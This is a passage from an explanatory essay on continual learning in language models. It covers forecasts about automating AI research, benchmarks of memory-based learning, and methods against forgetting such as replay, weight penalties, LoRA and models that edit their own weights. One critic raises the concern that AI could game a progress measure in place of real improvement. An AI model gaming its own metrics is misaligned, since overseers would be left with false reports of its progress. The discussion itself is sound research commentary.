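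In Patel's interview *Ilya Sutskever* (November 2025), Sutskever compared two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best, while the other practises for 100 hours, also does very well, and will probably have the better career. Today's models are like the first student with even more practice, because developers train them on every competition problem ever set and then generate more. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, without anyone scoring each turn of the wheel. Sutskever believes that some principle of machine learning explains this, but he wouldn't describe it, so outsiders have little to assess. If he is right, a daily training loop like Agent-2's could add one skill after another without making the model a better learner.

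He also says that a human being isn't an AGI by the usual definition, because people lack a huge amount of knowledge and rely on continual learning instead. He imagines releasing something like a "superintelligent 15-year-old", an eager student who knows little and learns to be a programmer or a doctor on the job.

### Can a model learn to learn by imitation?

Lambert expects frozen models with enough context to become indistinguishable from continual learners. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, argues against this in *You can't imitation-learn how to continual-learn* (March 2026). He defines a real continual learner as having a way of choosing its next action and a rule that permanently changes its weights to improve later choices. Byrnes thinks a network that is trained to imitate such a learner, and whose weights are then frozen, cannot reproduce what the learner does by changing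 its weights over millions of steps.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes proposes training a language model on text with all linear algebra (the mathematics of matrices) removed, then putting several linear algebra textbooks into its context window. He predicts that the model would fail on hard questions that the books don't answer directly. A network with *L* layers has at most *L* steps to process the text before it produces the next token. To understand eigenvectors, it first has to understand matrix multiplication, and before that matrices. If this takes more than *L* steps, the books remain gibberish however often the model goes back to them. A human student would also need weeks or months to learn the material, but her brain would be changing throughout that time.

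One critic replied that a model can write notes. Each token it writes goes back in at the bottom layer, so a model with *L* layers can take up to *T* × *L* steps in a row while writing *T* tokens. The model could work out what a matrix is, write an explanation suited to itself and build on that. Byrnes answered that the explanation is just another page of the textbook, which the model has to interpret from the beginning with the same weights. The critic still thinks reinforcement learning could teach a model to write notes it can use, and adds that automating AI research may not require new concepts as deep as those of linear algebra.

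Byrnes said that nobody had run the experiment, so the disagreement is about how much a good note can do. His argument is a much stronger objection to Lambert's plan than to *AI 2027*. He said that if a developer's code keeps collecting data and updating the weights, any continual learning comes from that code, not from imitation. He left open whether such a system could work.

### What agents with memory could do in 2026

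Some people at Anthropic were much more optimistic. In August 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had some evidence that continual learning was "not as difficult as it seems", as Transformer reports in *Teaching AI to learn* (2026). Douglas predicted that 2026 would bring a satisfying solution. In December, Patel predicted that AI companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning. He expected it to be real progress, but thought that reaching the human level could take another five to ten years.

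These forecasts are hard to score without an agreed standard for continual learning. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on the subject, told Transformer that a system would have to collect its own training data from whatever it encountered, work out what problem it was facing, and take in the new material without overwriting the old. Lambert has a lower standard and would accept a product that behaves as if it had learned.

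*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tested something close to Lambert's standard. In one of its six tasks, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. The tables have cryptic names, and prices are in cents for electronics but in dollars for other goods. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher the fewer it uses, so remembering how the database works improves its score. Halfway through, the tables get new names and some of what the agent has learned becomes false.

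To separate learning from general ability, they ran every system with and without its accumulated experience:

gain = (average score with experience − average score without) / (maximum score − average score without)

If an agent saves 20% of its queries without experience and 40% with it, out of a possible 100%, its gain is 0.2 / 0.8, or 25%. The best system in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with the full history of earlier tasks in its context window, gained an average of 25.4% across all six tasks. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad that it kept up to date. ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons, gained 8.6% and cost the most to run.

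So the second premise was too strong by 2026, at least if the employer cares about the whole system and not only its weights. An agent with a record of its past work does get better at the job. But agents still missed most of the possible improvement, although Asawa and colleagues note that for many of the tasks nobody knows what the best possible learner would do. Agents often relied too heavily on the latest examples, or kept a mistaken early belief after feedback had shown it was wrong. The full history also worked better than the notepad, which supports both Lambert and Patel. More context helped, as Lambert expected, and the shorter notes seem to have lost information, as Patel had found with Claude Code.

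Other tests found similar weaknesses. *ImplicitMemBench* (2026) examined whether 17 models could turn experience into automatic behaviour, such as no longer trying an action that keeps failing. None scored above 66% overall, and the models were far better at acquiring a preference (75.0%) than at learning not to do something (17.6%). *Measuring the Limits of Continual Learning for LLMs* (2026) tested models on news events, changes to programming tools and users' changing personal histories. It found systematic failures both in systems that look up stored information and in systems that train on it. Changing a model's weights therefore does not guarantee that it will use a new fact when the fact becomes relevant.

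Asawa and colleagues tested models such as Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4. Developers have since released stronger models, which may well score higher. A low score also doesn't show that poor learning is what limits a model's usefulness. Transformer wrote in January 2026 that language models had "taken over software engineering" without being able to learn in the strict sense. Software suits them unusually well because the code is already text, comments and files can hold the lessons of earlier work, and tests give quick feedback. Patel had made an exception for software in both of his essays. His claim is more convincing for jobs like the biologist's, where much of the skill is local and unwritten, than for the coding that drives the early part of *AI 2027*.

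## Does AI 2027 assume that continual learning has been solved?

*AI 2027* does not assume at first that continual learning has been solved. When Agent-2 starts its daily updates in January 2027, the scenario assumes only that a developer can keep retraining one central model on large amounts of scored data. Patel complained in 2025 that a single copy of a model can't learn a particular job from a few unscored corrections. *AI 2027* predicts that AI will gain that ability late in 2027, after it has taken over most of OpenBrain's research.

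### Daily retraining and learning on the job

Suppose a small furniture importer uses an AI agent as its bookkeeper. The owner notices that the agent has added a delivery charge to the value of the stock, and asks it to record such charges separately. A human bookkeeper would need to be told once or twice, but suppose the model needs 500 examples before its weights reliably reflect the rule.

If 10,000 other businesses use copies of the same model and want the same thing, the developer might collect 500 corrections in a morning, retrain the central model overnight and give every customer a better bookkeeper the next day. The model would still need many corrections to learn, but few customers would notice. But the importer also has its own habits, such as how long to wait before chasing a particular shop for money. Only one owner corrects the agent on these, perhaps once a week, so 500 corrections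 would take almost ten years.

Daily retraining can therefore make up for poor sample efficiency on tasks that are common or that the developer can simulate and score. It helps much less with knowledge that exists in only one office. An agent could keep a simple rule in stored memory, but much of what a bookkeeper knows about a business is hard to write down.

In *The data black hole at the center of AI* (June 2026), Patel estimated how much more data models learn from than people do. By adulthood a person has heard and read roughly 200 million tokens, while developers train leading models on tens to hundreds of trillions, which he calls close to a millionfold difference. The gap persists after pretraining. A student does a textbook problem once or twice, but in a common form of reinforcement learning the model attempts each task hundreds or thousands of times.

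Larger models learn more from each token, so one might hope that growth alone will close the gap. Patel's answer uses the Chinchilla scaling law, a formula that DeepMind researchers fitted to the results of many training runs:

*L* = *E* + *A*/*N*ᵅ + *B*/*D*ᵝ

*L* is the model's prediction error, *N* is its number of weights, *D* is the amount of training text, and *E* is the error that remains however large *N* and *D* become. When a developer splits a fixed amount of computation between *N* and *D* to minimize *L*, α*A*/*N*ᵅ equals β*B*/*D*ᵝ. If the model were then made infinitely large, the term with *N* would disappear, and the term with *D* could grow by a factor of 1 + β/α without raising the error above its original level. The developer could therefore reduce the data by a factor of (1 + β/α)^(1/β). With the published values, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5, which Patel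 rounds to ten.

A tenfold saving is tiny compared with a millionfold gap, and Patel concludes that people are on a different curve. The formula covers only pretraining, so it doesn't rule out better learning within a session. But if he is right, bigger versions of the present method won't learn the way people do, and somebody has to find a better learning algorithm, as the AIs do in *AI 2027*.

### When do the agents become efficient learners?

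In the scenario, AI starts 2027 about as data-efficient as it was in 2025 and passes human level by the end of the year, according to its authors' comments in online discussions. Combined with the published text, these comments give the following order.

| Month in 2027 | Ability at research | Ability to learn |
|---|---|---|
| January | Agent-2 almost matches the best research engineers | daily retraining, with the data efficiency of 2025 |
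| March | Agent-3 codes better than any human | a better way to learn from expensive solutions |
| September | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human | still about 4,000 times less compute-efficient than the brain |
| December | AI is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task | more data-efficient than people |

The figure of 4,000 refers to computation. The authors wanted to give one for data but couldn't settle on a good definition. A learner can use very little data and a great deal of computation, for example by spending a year thinking about one correction.

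Greenblatt estimates that a human lifetime involves 3 × 10²³ operations. A learner 4,000 times less efficient would need about 1.2 × 10²⁷ to learn as much. Dean forecasts 10²⁸ operations for Agent-4's own training period, enough for about eight lifetimes of learning at that efficiency. The inefficiency matters less because OpenBrain trains the model once and then runs 300,000 copies of it.

In *AI 2027*, people also supply some of the missing ability for the first half of the year. In January, Agent-2's research taste is only as good as a 25th-percentile OpenBrain scientist's. In June, the best human researchers still contribute judgement and planning that the AIs have found hard to match, and research would slow by 50% without the human staff. By September, the humans can barely follow what is happening. So between June and September the AIs have to learn what experienced researchers learned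 over years at work, which they do in the story by practising on scored group research tasks.

AI 2027 and Patel's 2025 essay also disagree about office work. In the scenario, OpenBrain releases Agent-3-mini in July, and the model is better than the typical OpenBrain employee and hugely useful for remote jobs. According to AI 2027, AI is still less data-efficient than people at that point. Patel thought that such a model could take over many tasks but few whole jobs.

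### Kokotajlo's reply to Patel

Kokotajlo answered Patel's essay soon after it appeared. He agreed with most of it and wrote that their only serious disagreement was about when continual learning would arrive. Patel gave a 50% chance that AI would learn on the job as well as people by 2032, while Kokotajlo gave a 50% chance of flexible online learning by the end of 2028.

Their forecasts for what would come before that were similar. Patel thought there was a 50% chance that AI could do a small business's taxes from start to finish by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo considered this roughly as hard as the work of the "superhuman coder" in *AI 2027*, a system that does any coding task as well as a leading company's best engineer, but faster and more cheaply. He expected a superhuman coder in early 2028.

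Kokotajlo also explained that the daily updates were meant to be rounds of fine-tuning, a short period of further training on an existing model. The developer adds a round every week and eventually every day, and an increasing share of the data comes from real work. He called the early 2027 version "janky" and said that more elegant methods replace it around the middle of the year. His explanation makes clear that he didn't regard daily fine-tuning as a solution to the problem Patel had described. The published story doesn't mention weekly rounds or say that Agent-2 trains on records of its own job.

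He expected faster research to produce the solution. He argued that algorithmic progress speeds up once AI has automated coding, and speeds up again once AI has automated the rest of AI research. An invention that people would intuitively expect in 2032 would then arrive later in the same year as the superhuman coder.

The arithmetic works if one accepts the story's research speeds. Suppose that in early 2028 human researchers are four years away from flexible online learning. If AI makes research four times as fast, as Agent-3 does in March 2027, the work takes one year. If AI makes it ten times as fast, as it does by June, the work takes less than five months.

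But the multiplier only shortens the time that people would have taken without AI. If they would have needed thirty years, research at ten times the speed would still take three. And the calculation fails if the AIs have to be good at learning on the job before they can speed up research that much.

### Would the researchers need to learn on the job first?

AI research also relies on knowledge gained on the job. Someone who has worked on a model for six months knows which measurements are unreliable and why a promising idea failed, and may never have written any of it down. If AI can't learn such things, it may not be able to replace the researchers, in which case the acceleration in research that was supposed to produce better learning would never start.

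A reader who put questions to the *AI 2027* team considered it a crux whether agents that aren't data-efficient could design successors that are, as the scenario requires, and was inclined to bet against it. A commenter on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk, objected to an earlier step. The commenter agreed that AI companies might be on the way to automating their research by early 2027, but predicted that a system trained like Agent-2 wouldn't have Agent-2's abilities. The comment included no detailed argument, so it is more useful as a forecast to check than as a reason to doubt the scenario.

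Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that within a few years models will be superhuman at the engineering side of the work, running experiments across huge numbers of chips. He thinks this will make it much easier to tinker with models but "will not make our models dramatically different in nature". On this view, automated coding makes good ideas more valuable because they become easier to carry out, but it doesn't supply the ideas.

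Greenblatt agreed with Kokotajlo that automated AI research would come before human-level learning on the job, as it does in *AI 2027*, but his timeline was years longer. His median for when AI would start to change the world drastically was about 2032, close to Patel's.

AI research is also unusually well suited to this approach. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) points out that AI companies have complete access to the workplace where this research happens, because it is their own. If a model is bad at some part of the research, its developer can watch it fail, record experts doing the work properly, and build a test and a set of exercises. To do the same for the biologist's slides or the importer's customers, an AI company would first need access to those businesses.

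### What happens when the AIs invent something new?

Forethought, a research organisation, still expects weak sample efficiency to hold the AIs back considerably. It considers the point at which an AI company would make as much progress with only its AIs as with only its human researchers. Together, they might make about ten times as much progress as the humans alone. But the AIs would have reached this point by training on an enormous amount of human writing about present methods. They learn about the transformer, the design behind today's language models, far more from millions of tutorials, forum answers and working programs than from the paper that introduced it.

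If the AIs invent a replacement for the transformer, there will be no tutorials or existing code for it. A human researcher could read the AIs' report, try the method for a few weeks and get good at it. An AI that needs thousands of examples can't, so it may drop below human level at research on the new architecture. Adding the report to the next round of training data would help only a little. Forethought calls this the "paradigm tax".

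The AIs can make up for the missing tutorials and programs by writing their own and training on them. A daily loop like Agent-2's would suit this, since its purpose is to turn computing power into training data. Producing the data this way would be expensive, and Forethought notes that models trained only on synthetic data often do worse than models trained on a mixture that includes human work.

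Forethought concludes that the tax slows an intelligence explosion without preventing it. Suppose three successive advances would have taken twelve, six and three months. If each takes 50% longer, they take eighteen, nine and four and a half. The total rises from 21 months to 31.5, but each step is still half as long as the one before. This conclusion depends on the tax staying about the same size for each advance, which is plausible if the AIs never have human writing about a new method to learn from. But the tax may be larger than average for the first replacement for the transformer, because the AIs have to master it with the poor learning methods they already have.

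The benefit would be large if they managed it. A network trained to play chess is useless at Go, but the learning algorithm behind AlphaZero, a program that taught itself board games, worked for both. Forethought therefore expects an efficient learning algorithm developed inside a datacentre to work on ordinary jobs too, though collecting data from those jobs might take a few months. The importer's agent would still need to spend some time keeping the books, but it could learn from the corrections an owner actually gives.

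### Patel changes his forecast

Patel's two positions were compatible from the start. In December 2025, he described himself as moderately bearish in the short term and "explosively bullish" in the long term. He just doubted that AI without continual learning would discover how to achieve it.

By June 2026 he was less sure. He wrote in *The data black hole at the center of AI* that the companies' plan was to automate AI research first and have the automated researchers solve sample efficiency. He thought the question to answer was whether AI without human-level sample efficiency could do this, and left it for a later essay. He complained that people either dismissed the idea that AI could speed up AI research or assumed "that God pops out the other end".

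On 13 November, Patel (2026) wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that AI as good as the best human AI researchers was at most a couple of years away, and possibly only a couple of months. He expected AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly as early as 2027. Earlier in the year, he would have said that was at least most of a decade away.

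Part of his evidence came from inside the companies. The evaluation organisation METR spent three months at Anthropic and found that progress on well-scoped tasks was twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because of AI. Anthropic reported that its model Claude was leading more than 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. These figures support the first part of Kokotajlo's sequence, since the acceleration came before anyone had built a model that learns on the job like a person. They are weaker evidence for the rest, because a lack of experience probably matters least on well-scoped tasks, where somebody has already decided what to do.

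AI's progress in mathematics influenced Patel more. In 2023 models couldn't reliably add four-digit numbers, and in the autumn of 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He quotes the philosopher Toby Ord's observation that there is very little evidence of AI asking powerful questions or founding new fields of mathematics, and replies that AI solved the problem without being able to do either. He thinks this weakness matters even less in AI research, because mathematicians want to understand things, while AI companies mainly want recipes that make training cheaper or models smarter, and trying thousands of possible recipes could be extremely valuable.

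His example is the transformer. Researchers had its main ingredient, attention, before the 2017 transformer paper, and Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the design two years earlier. If a better learning algorithm is also a combination of known ideas, persistent AIs that have read everything have a good chance of finding it. Patel had stressed in 2025 that people have long searched for such an algorithm. That suggests it is harder to find than the transformer was, but the evidence is weaker now that AI has solved mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades.

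### What was left of the bottleneck

Patel answered objections to the essay on 24 November, in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026). One commenter, who uses AI at work every day and saw nothing like what Patel described, doubted that Patel used it daily in a real job. Patel replied that he had been arguing for a year and a half that models lack basic learning abilities, which makes them less productive. He says GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems "but it can't be my video editor". He still rejects the idea that a system like GPT-6 could automate all white-collar work.

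He no longer believes that this weakness prevents AI from automating AI research. He now expects AI that is unusually good at research to make as much progress in a single year as there was between GPT-3 and GPT-6, and to produce successors whose abilities are as general as people's. He still thinks AI can't do most jobs today because it learns poorly on the job, but he no longer sees this as a reason to expect that limit to last until the 2030s. In 2025, Kokotajlo had defended essentially the same order, with AI automating research first and becoming generally capable afterward.

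His argument depends on being able to score progress. Developers already guide pretraining by measuring how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Patel also suggests timing how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never played, which would directly test sample efficiency. A thousand copies of a model could each try a different learning algorithm on ten unfamiliar games, and the AIs could then keep the algorithm that needed the fewest hours of play. No one has to score the importer's corrections, because the scoring happens earlier, when the AIs are choosing how the bookkeeper will learn.

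Cindy Wu, who responded to the essay, thinks Patel skips the hard part, because defining a measure that AI can improve without gaming it is most of the work of building AGI. A learning algorithm might do well on ten new games because they resemble the games its developer used for practice, but be hopeless at bookkeeping. Patel replies that real advances in learning show up on many measures at once. The transformer's inventors wanted better translation, and it turned out to be good at generating images too. Using many unrelated tests would make gaming harder, but someone still has to check that the tests represent the jobs people want done.

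Wu also asks where the training data would come from. On this question, Patel cites a study he helped fund, which compared public collections of training text from 2019 to 2026 with model designs from the same years. Better data accounted for more of the improvement in pretraining than better designs did, and the data had improved mainly through filtering and synthetic text. Machine learning researchers can filter and generate text without expertise in any other field, so perhaps AIs that do research can too. But the study covers only pretraining, so it doesn't address Patel's point from June that post-training each new skill takes examples and marking schemes from at least hundreds of human experts.

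### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Kokotajlo discussed these forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, in Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (27 November 2026). They disagreed mainly about the chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at 10% to 20%.

Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He thought progress would then probably accelerate a lot, and data inefficiency and other current limitations would "melt away relatively quickly", leaving AI that learns quickly and flexibly from all sorts of experience. He had described the same sequence in his reply to Patel seventeen months earlier.

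Erdil doubts the acceleration. Kokotajlo's forecast requires AI to keep finding ways to get more research out of roughly the same chips and real-world data, with each improvement helping to produce the next over many rounds. Erdil doesn't think there is enough evidence to be confident of that. His median forecast for the full automation of work is 2040. If he is right, AI could automate a great deal of research and still take many years to become an efficient learner, because the gains would run out too early.

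Tadepalli (2026), at the research organisation GovAI, addressed the question with a model of AI research in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. In the model, with chips and human labour held fixed, progress sustains itself only if AI takes over new kinds of research task fast enough and also becomes efficient enough, fast enough, at the tasks it already performs, where efficiency means work done per unit of computation. Faster improvement in one can't make up for slow improvement in the other. Using data on recent progress, Tadepalli finds that AI is probably taking over new tasks fast enough, but that the rate of efficiency improvement is borderline. Progress became self-sustaining in 49% of simulations, and uncertainty about the rate of efficiency improvement accounted for 45% of the uncertainty in the result.

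The 49% looks close to Kokotajlo's figure, but it has no deadline, whereas he and Erdil were talking about the next three years. Forethought adds a reason for caution similar to Erdil's, which is that some improvements to algorithms only help when developers also train larger models on more data. If progress would be half as fast without that growth in computing power, an intelligence explosion could very plausibly fail to happen.

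Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil's predictions for that year are more modest, and include AI that can beat any video game on Steam, the online games shop. In summarizing that prediction, Patel doesn't say how much practice the AI would get. Beating a new game after an afternoon of play would be evidence of efficient learning, but an AI that needed a million attempts would be learning the way Agent-2 does in its daily training.

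## Can a model's weights be updated repeatedly in practice?

A company can update a model's weights every few hours and still have a working product. Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, has done this with two of its coding models. Nobody has publicly shown that this works for months on a model as general as Agent-2. Each update to such a model could damage skills that the new data doesn't cover.

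### How the damage builds up

In a toy example, a network has a single weight, *w*. Its error is (*w* − 1)² on an old task and (*w* − 3)² on a new one. Training on the old task sets *w* to 1, where that task's error is zero. If the developer then trains only on the new task, *w* moves to 3 and the error on the old task rises to 4. The error would be 1 on each task at *w* = 2, but training continues past that point because the new task's error is still falling.

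A real network has billions of weights, so some setting of them usually handles both tasks well, but training needs some information about the old task to find it. Daily updates create many chances for this kind of forgetting. If every update removed 0.1% of a model's remaining ability at some neglected skill, a single day's tests would probably miss the loss, but about 31% of the ability would be gone after a year.

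Long training can also make a network worse at learning anything new, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Sutton and Mahmood demonstrated this in 2023 by training a network on a series of 2,000 tasks, each of which was to tell two kinds of picture apart. The network reached 89% accuracy on an early task but only 77% on the last, about as good as a simple linear model. Over time, some units stop responding to any input, and some weights grow so large that an ordinary update hardly changes them. To counter this, the researchers kept resetting a few of the least useful units. Their networks were tiny compared with a language model, so we can't tell from this result how soon Agent-2 would have the problem, if ever.

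### Protecting old skills

The simplest remedy is replay, mixing old examples into the new training data. In the one-weight network, equal amounts of old and new data would settle *w* at 2. But the developer has to keep a growing archive of old data. If each day's update has room for 10,000 old examples, after a year it can include about 27 from each earlier day. OpenBrain could use replay more easily than most companies because it can rerun its set tasks at any time.

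Another remedy penalises the model for moving away from an earlier version of itself. In 2017 DeepMind researchers proposed a well-known form of this called elastic weight consolidation, which adds a term to the error that training tries to reduce:

*E*(θ) = *E*_new(θ) + (λ/2) × Σᵢ *F*ᵢ(θᵢ − θᵢ\*)²

*E*_new is the error on the new task, θᵢ is the current value of weight *i*, and θᵢ\* is its value before the new training began. *F*ᵢ is an estimate of how much the old tasks depend on that weight, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Σᵢ is the sum over all weights. The more the old tasks depend on a weight, the larger the penalty for changing it. If λ*F*/2 equals 1 in the one-weight network, the penalty is (*w* − 1)² and *w* settles at 2 again, this time without any old data.

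For language models, developers more often penalise changes in behaviour than changes in the weights. In reinforcement learning, they can train the model to maximise

*J*(θ) = average of [*r*(*x*, *y*) − β × log(*p*(*y* | *x*, θ) / *p*(*y* | *x*, θ₀))].

The score *r* and the probability *p* mean the same as in Agent-2's loop. θ₀ is the frozen weights of a reference model, and β sets how much the difference between the current model and the reference model counts. The average is over attempts that the current model writes. The average of the logarithm is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when both models give every answer the same probability.

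Suppose the reference model answers a question "yes" half the time, and the scorer gives one point for "yes" and none for "no". Without a penalty, training would push the model towards always answering "yes". With β = 1, *J* is highest when the model answers "yes" about 73% of the time. With β = 0.1, the penalty has little effect, and *J* is highest when the model answers "yes" more than 99.9% of the time.

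In continuous training, the developer also has to choose the reference checkpoint. Always using the previous day's checkpoint keeps each daily update small, but a year of small updates in one direction can still add up to a large change. If the reference is instead fixed at the start of the year, the penalty limits the total change, including the improvements the developer wants.

A developer can also leave the original weights unchanged and train a small module beside them, much like Karpathy's idea of a small set of extra weights for each user. The most common method is low-rank adaptation, or LoRA. It replaces a weight matrix *W* with *W* + *BA*, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices and only they are trained. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million weights, a rank-8 module has 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Switching the module off restores the old model exactly. But if the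 developer keeps training the same module on new material, the updates interfere with each other. *Language Models Need Sleep*, by Google researchers Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026), lists LoRA among the methods that often lead to catastrophic forgetting when updates repeat.

How much a model forgets also depends on where its training text comes from. When a model learns to imitate text from a person or another model, it has to raise the probability of sentences it would rarely have written, which shifts many other probabilities too. Training a model on its own better attempts reinforces things it already does some of the time. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal of MIT found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than imitation for about this reason. The amount a model forgot depended closely on how far its answers on the new task had moved from the original model's, and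 reinforcement learning tended to find solutions that stayed closer to the original.

Imitation training can have some of the same benefit if it uses self-distillation. The developer puts a worked example in the context window, where the model can learn from it temporarily, and then trains the model to respond the same way without the example. Most of Agent-2's reinforcement learning already uses its own attempts. It also trains on recordings of human workers, which are probably the part of its training most likely to cause forgetting because they aren't its own attempts.

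### Nested Learning and sleep

Google proposes building a network whose parts change at different speeds. *Introducing Nested Learning* (Behrouz and Mirrokni, 2025) treats a model as a set of smaller learning problems, one inside another. In this view, an ordinary language model has only two speeds. Its attention layers respond to every new token until the session ends, while the layers that store general knowledge stay frozen.

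Nested Learning adds intermediate speeds by chaining several blocks of weights, each with its own update interval. A block adds up the corrections it would have made over an interval of *C* steps, then applies them all at once. Suppose three blocks have intervals of 10, 1,000 and 100,000 tokens. After 100,000 tokens, the fastest block has changed 10,000 times, the middle one 100 times and the slowest once. A detail from a single conversation can change the fast block immediately, while the slow block receives only the net correction from a much longer stretch of text.

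Google built a test model called Hope on this principle. It predicted text more accurately than standard transformers, which is encouraging but doesn't show how it would handle hundreds of updates in a row. In the sleep paper, Behrouz and colleagues write that Hope's design can only postpone forgetting, because new knowledge still has to fit into a network of the same size. Forgetting can also return when all the blocks update at the same time.

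The sleep framework addresses the shortage of space. The model alternates between taking in new material and periods with little or no input, in which it goes through these steps:

1. It unlocks some unused weights in a slower block and switches off some weights in a faster one.
2. The smaller version of the model, from before the new weights were available, acts as the teacher. It writes text that draws on what it recently learned.
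3. The larger version sees part of that text and tries to continue it. Training rewards continuations close to the teacher's, so the recent knowledge moves into the new, slower weights.
4. In a stage called dreaming, the model generates practice material about the new knowledge and trains on it by reinforcement learning. The network also combines parts that normally handle unrelated subjects, to connect the new knowledge with the old.

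Karpathy said in 2025 that language models lacked something like this sleep stage. Behrouz and colleagues tested their version on learning facts, learning from a few examples, handling long texts and continual learning, and they report that it helped. They also found that increasing the number of weights in use was important. The method therefore reduces competition between old and new knowledge by giving new knowledge its own weights. A model that slept every night for years would need a large reserve of unused weights or some way to decide what knowledge to discard.

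### Models that write their own updates

In all of these methods, engineers decide how new material becomes training data. In 2025, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues at MIT presented the Self-Adapting Language Model (SEAL), which does part of this itself. The model reads a passage and writes a "self-edit", in this case a list of statements that follow from the passage. A small LoRA module trains on the list, and the model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. Reinforcement learning makes the model more likely to write self-edits like those that led to better answers.

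Training on the passage alone raised the share of correct answers only from 32.7% to 33.5%. After two rounds of learning to write self-edits, the model scored 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% it reached by training on study notes from GPT-4.1, a much larger model. This partly answers Patel's doubt about whether a model could turn general information into useful practice for itself. But the method needed test questions to learn from, and trying out each self-edit took 30 to 45 seconds. SEAL also doesn't solve forgetting. When the researchers applied self-edits for one passage after another, the model gradually got worse on the earlier passages.

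In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) went further and had a model change its own weights directly. They gave Qwen3.5 27B, an open model with 27 billion weights, a copy of its weights, its marked answers to mathematics problems and a programming session. It could run itself up to 20 times and run code up to 200 times. The software blocked ordinary training, so any new weight values had to come from a program the model wrote.

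In one session, the model noticed that 80.5% of its answers hit the length limit, although 96% of those it finished were correct. It compared its internal activity on finished and unfinished answers and looked for a direction, *u*, that separated them. It tried to weaken this direction in the late layers, found in tests that this made things worse, and moved to layer 8. There it used 20 answers of each kind and changed two weight matrices by the rule

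*W* ← *W* − 0.05*uu*ᵀ*W*,

which removes 5% of what a matrix writes along *u*. On 490 new problems, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

The larger gains came when the software tested each edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to keep it. The model withdrew its edit in five of eight sessions and submitted an edit in the other three. The best edit raised accuracy by 6.6 percentage points, to 63.8%. It increased one setting by 0.5 in every layer of a certain type, and fewer answers then ran out of space. In one example, the unedited model repeated the same sentence 549 times without answering. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from finishing more answers, and there is little sign that the model learned new mathematics.

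The experiment also provides little evidence about repeated updating, because each of the eight sessions began from the original weights and each accepted edit replaced the previous one. Applying the edits on top of one another might have combined their gains or broken the model.

Fan and colleagues also tested whether the model could repair damage. They overwrote eight rows of one matrix in a copy of the model with strong noise, which reduced its accuracy from 58.5% to zero. The model located the matrix by its abnormally large values and capped them, bringing accuracy back to 33.0%. It also changed 19 other matrices, and capping only the damaged one would have given 55.0%. The same kind of inspection is unlikely to find forgetting, which spreads small changes across a huge number of weights instead of creating a single obvious fault.

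Smaller models in the same family did badly. The one with 2 billion weights made no edit. Those with 4 and 9 billion added random noise to their own weights, and the 9-billion model submitted an edit that reduced its accuracy from 47.5% to zero, even though none of its own tests had supported such a change. Models' ability to edit their own weights is very new, and stronger models may be much better at it.

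### Can notes do the job instead?

If stored memory worked well enough, an agent could improve at its job with no change to its weights and no risk to its older skills. To test whether it does, researchers have to separate learning from luck and general ability. *AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) does this by controlling the order and content of the tasks. In one set of sequences, later tasks are designed to reuse part of an earlier solution, some evidence or a way of working. The other set puts tasks in a row without planning for reuse, as many earlier tests had done.

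Researchers compared several memory designs on coding, research and language tasks. On simple sequences of tasks, bad designs did almost as well as good ones, since the agent often had nothing useful to remember. Controlled sequences showed clearer differences in how well each design learned new things. On simple sequences and unfamiliar tasks, memory often helped only a little and sometimes made the agent worse. An agent that retrieves an old solution to a problem that only looks similar can do worse than one that starts from scratch.

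The best system in Continual Learning Bench captured about a quarter of the possible improvement. Asawa and colleagues split each system's gain into stability and plasticity. Stability measures how much past experience helped on the first problem after conditions changed, before the agent had any feedback on the new conditions. Plasticity measures how much the agent then gained within those conditions.

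One of the benchmark's tasks shows why an agent needs both stability and the ability to adapt. The agent maps which radio frequencies are in use across 90 scans, and some transmitters go silent for long periods. A good agent keeps a silent transmitter on its map and adds new ones as they appear. Across the benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with a notepad was the most stable system but adapted less well to new information. The same model with its full history adapted faster. GPT-5.4 with its full history showed almost no stability, so most of its gain came from repeated exposure to the same conditions. Agents whose weights never change face the same conflict between keeping old information and learning new information as networks that train on one task after another.

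Results also varied widely by task. Claude Code, working as one long session, captured 65.1% of the possible gain in a sales forecasting task. No system learned much in a task about the spread of disease, apparently because misleading correlations drew the systems away from the real pattern. Asawa and colleagues tested no method that updates weights, so their results don't show whether daily retraining would have done better. In July 2026, Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* found little evidence of learning over repeated plays of Earthborne Rangers, a complex board game.

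The two approaches can help each other. *SCLATE* (2026) tested ten combinations of agent software and memory on ten models and found that an added memory system didn't reliably beat the memory already built into the software. The researchers then trained the weights of a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, while it worked with such systems. After training, the model wrote more detailed notes and read 6.8 times fewer lines of files, and its success rate on a set of real programming problems rose by 16.7 percentage points. A developer could therefore train a model once to take and use good notes, then rely on the notes for daily learning.

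### Cursor's retraining loops

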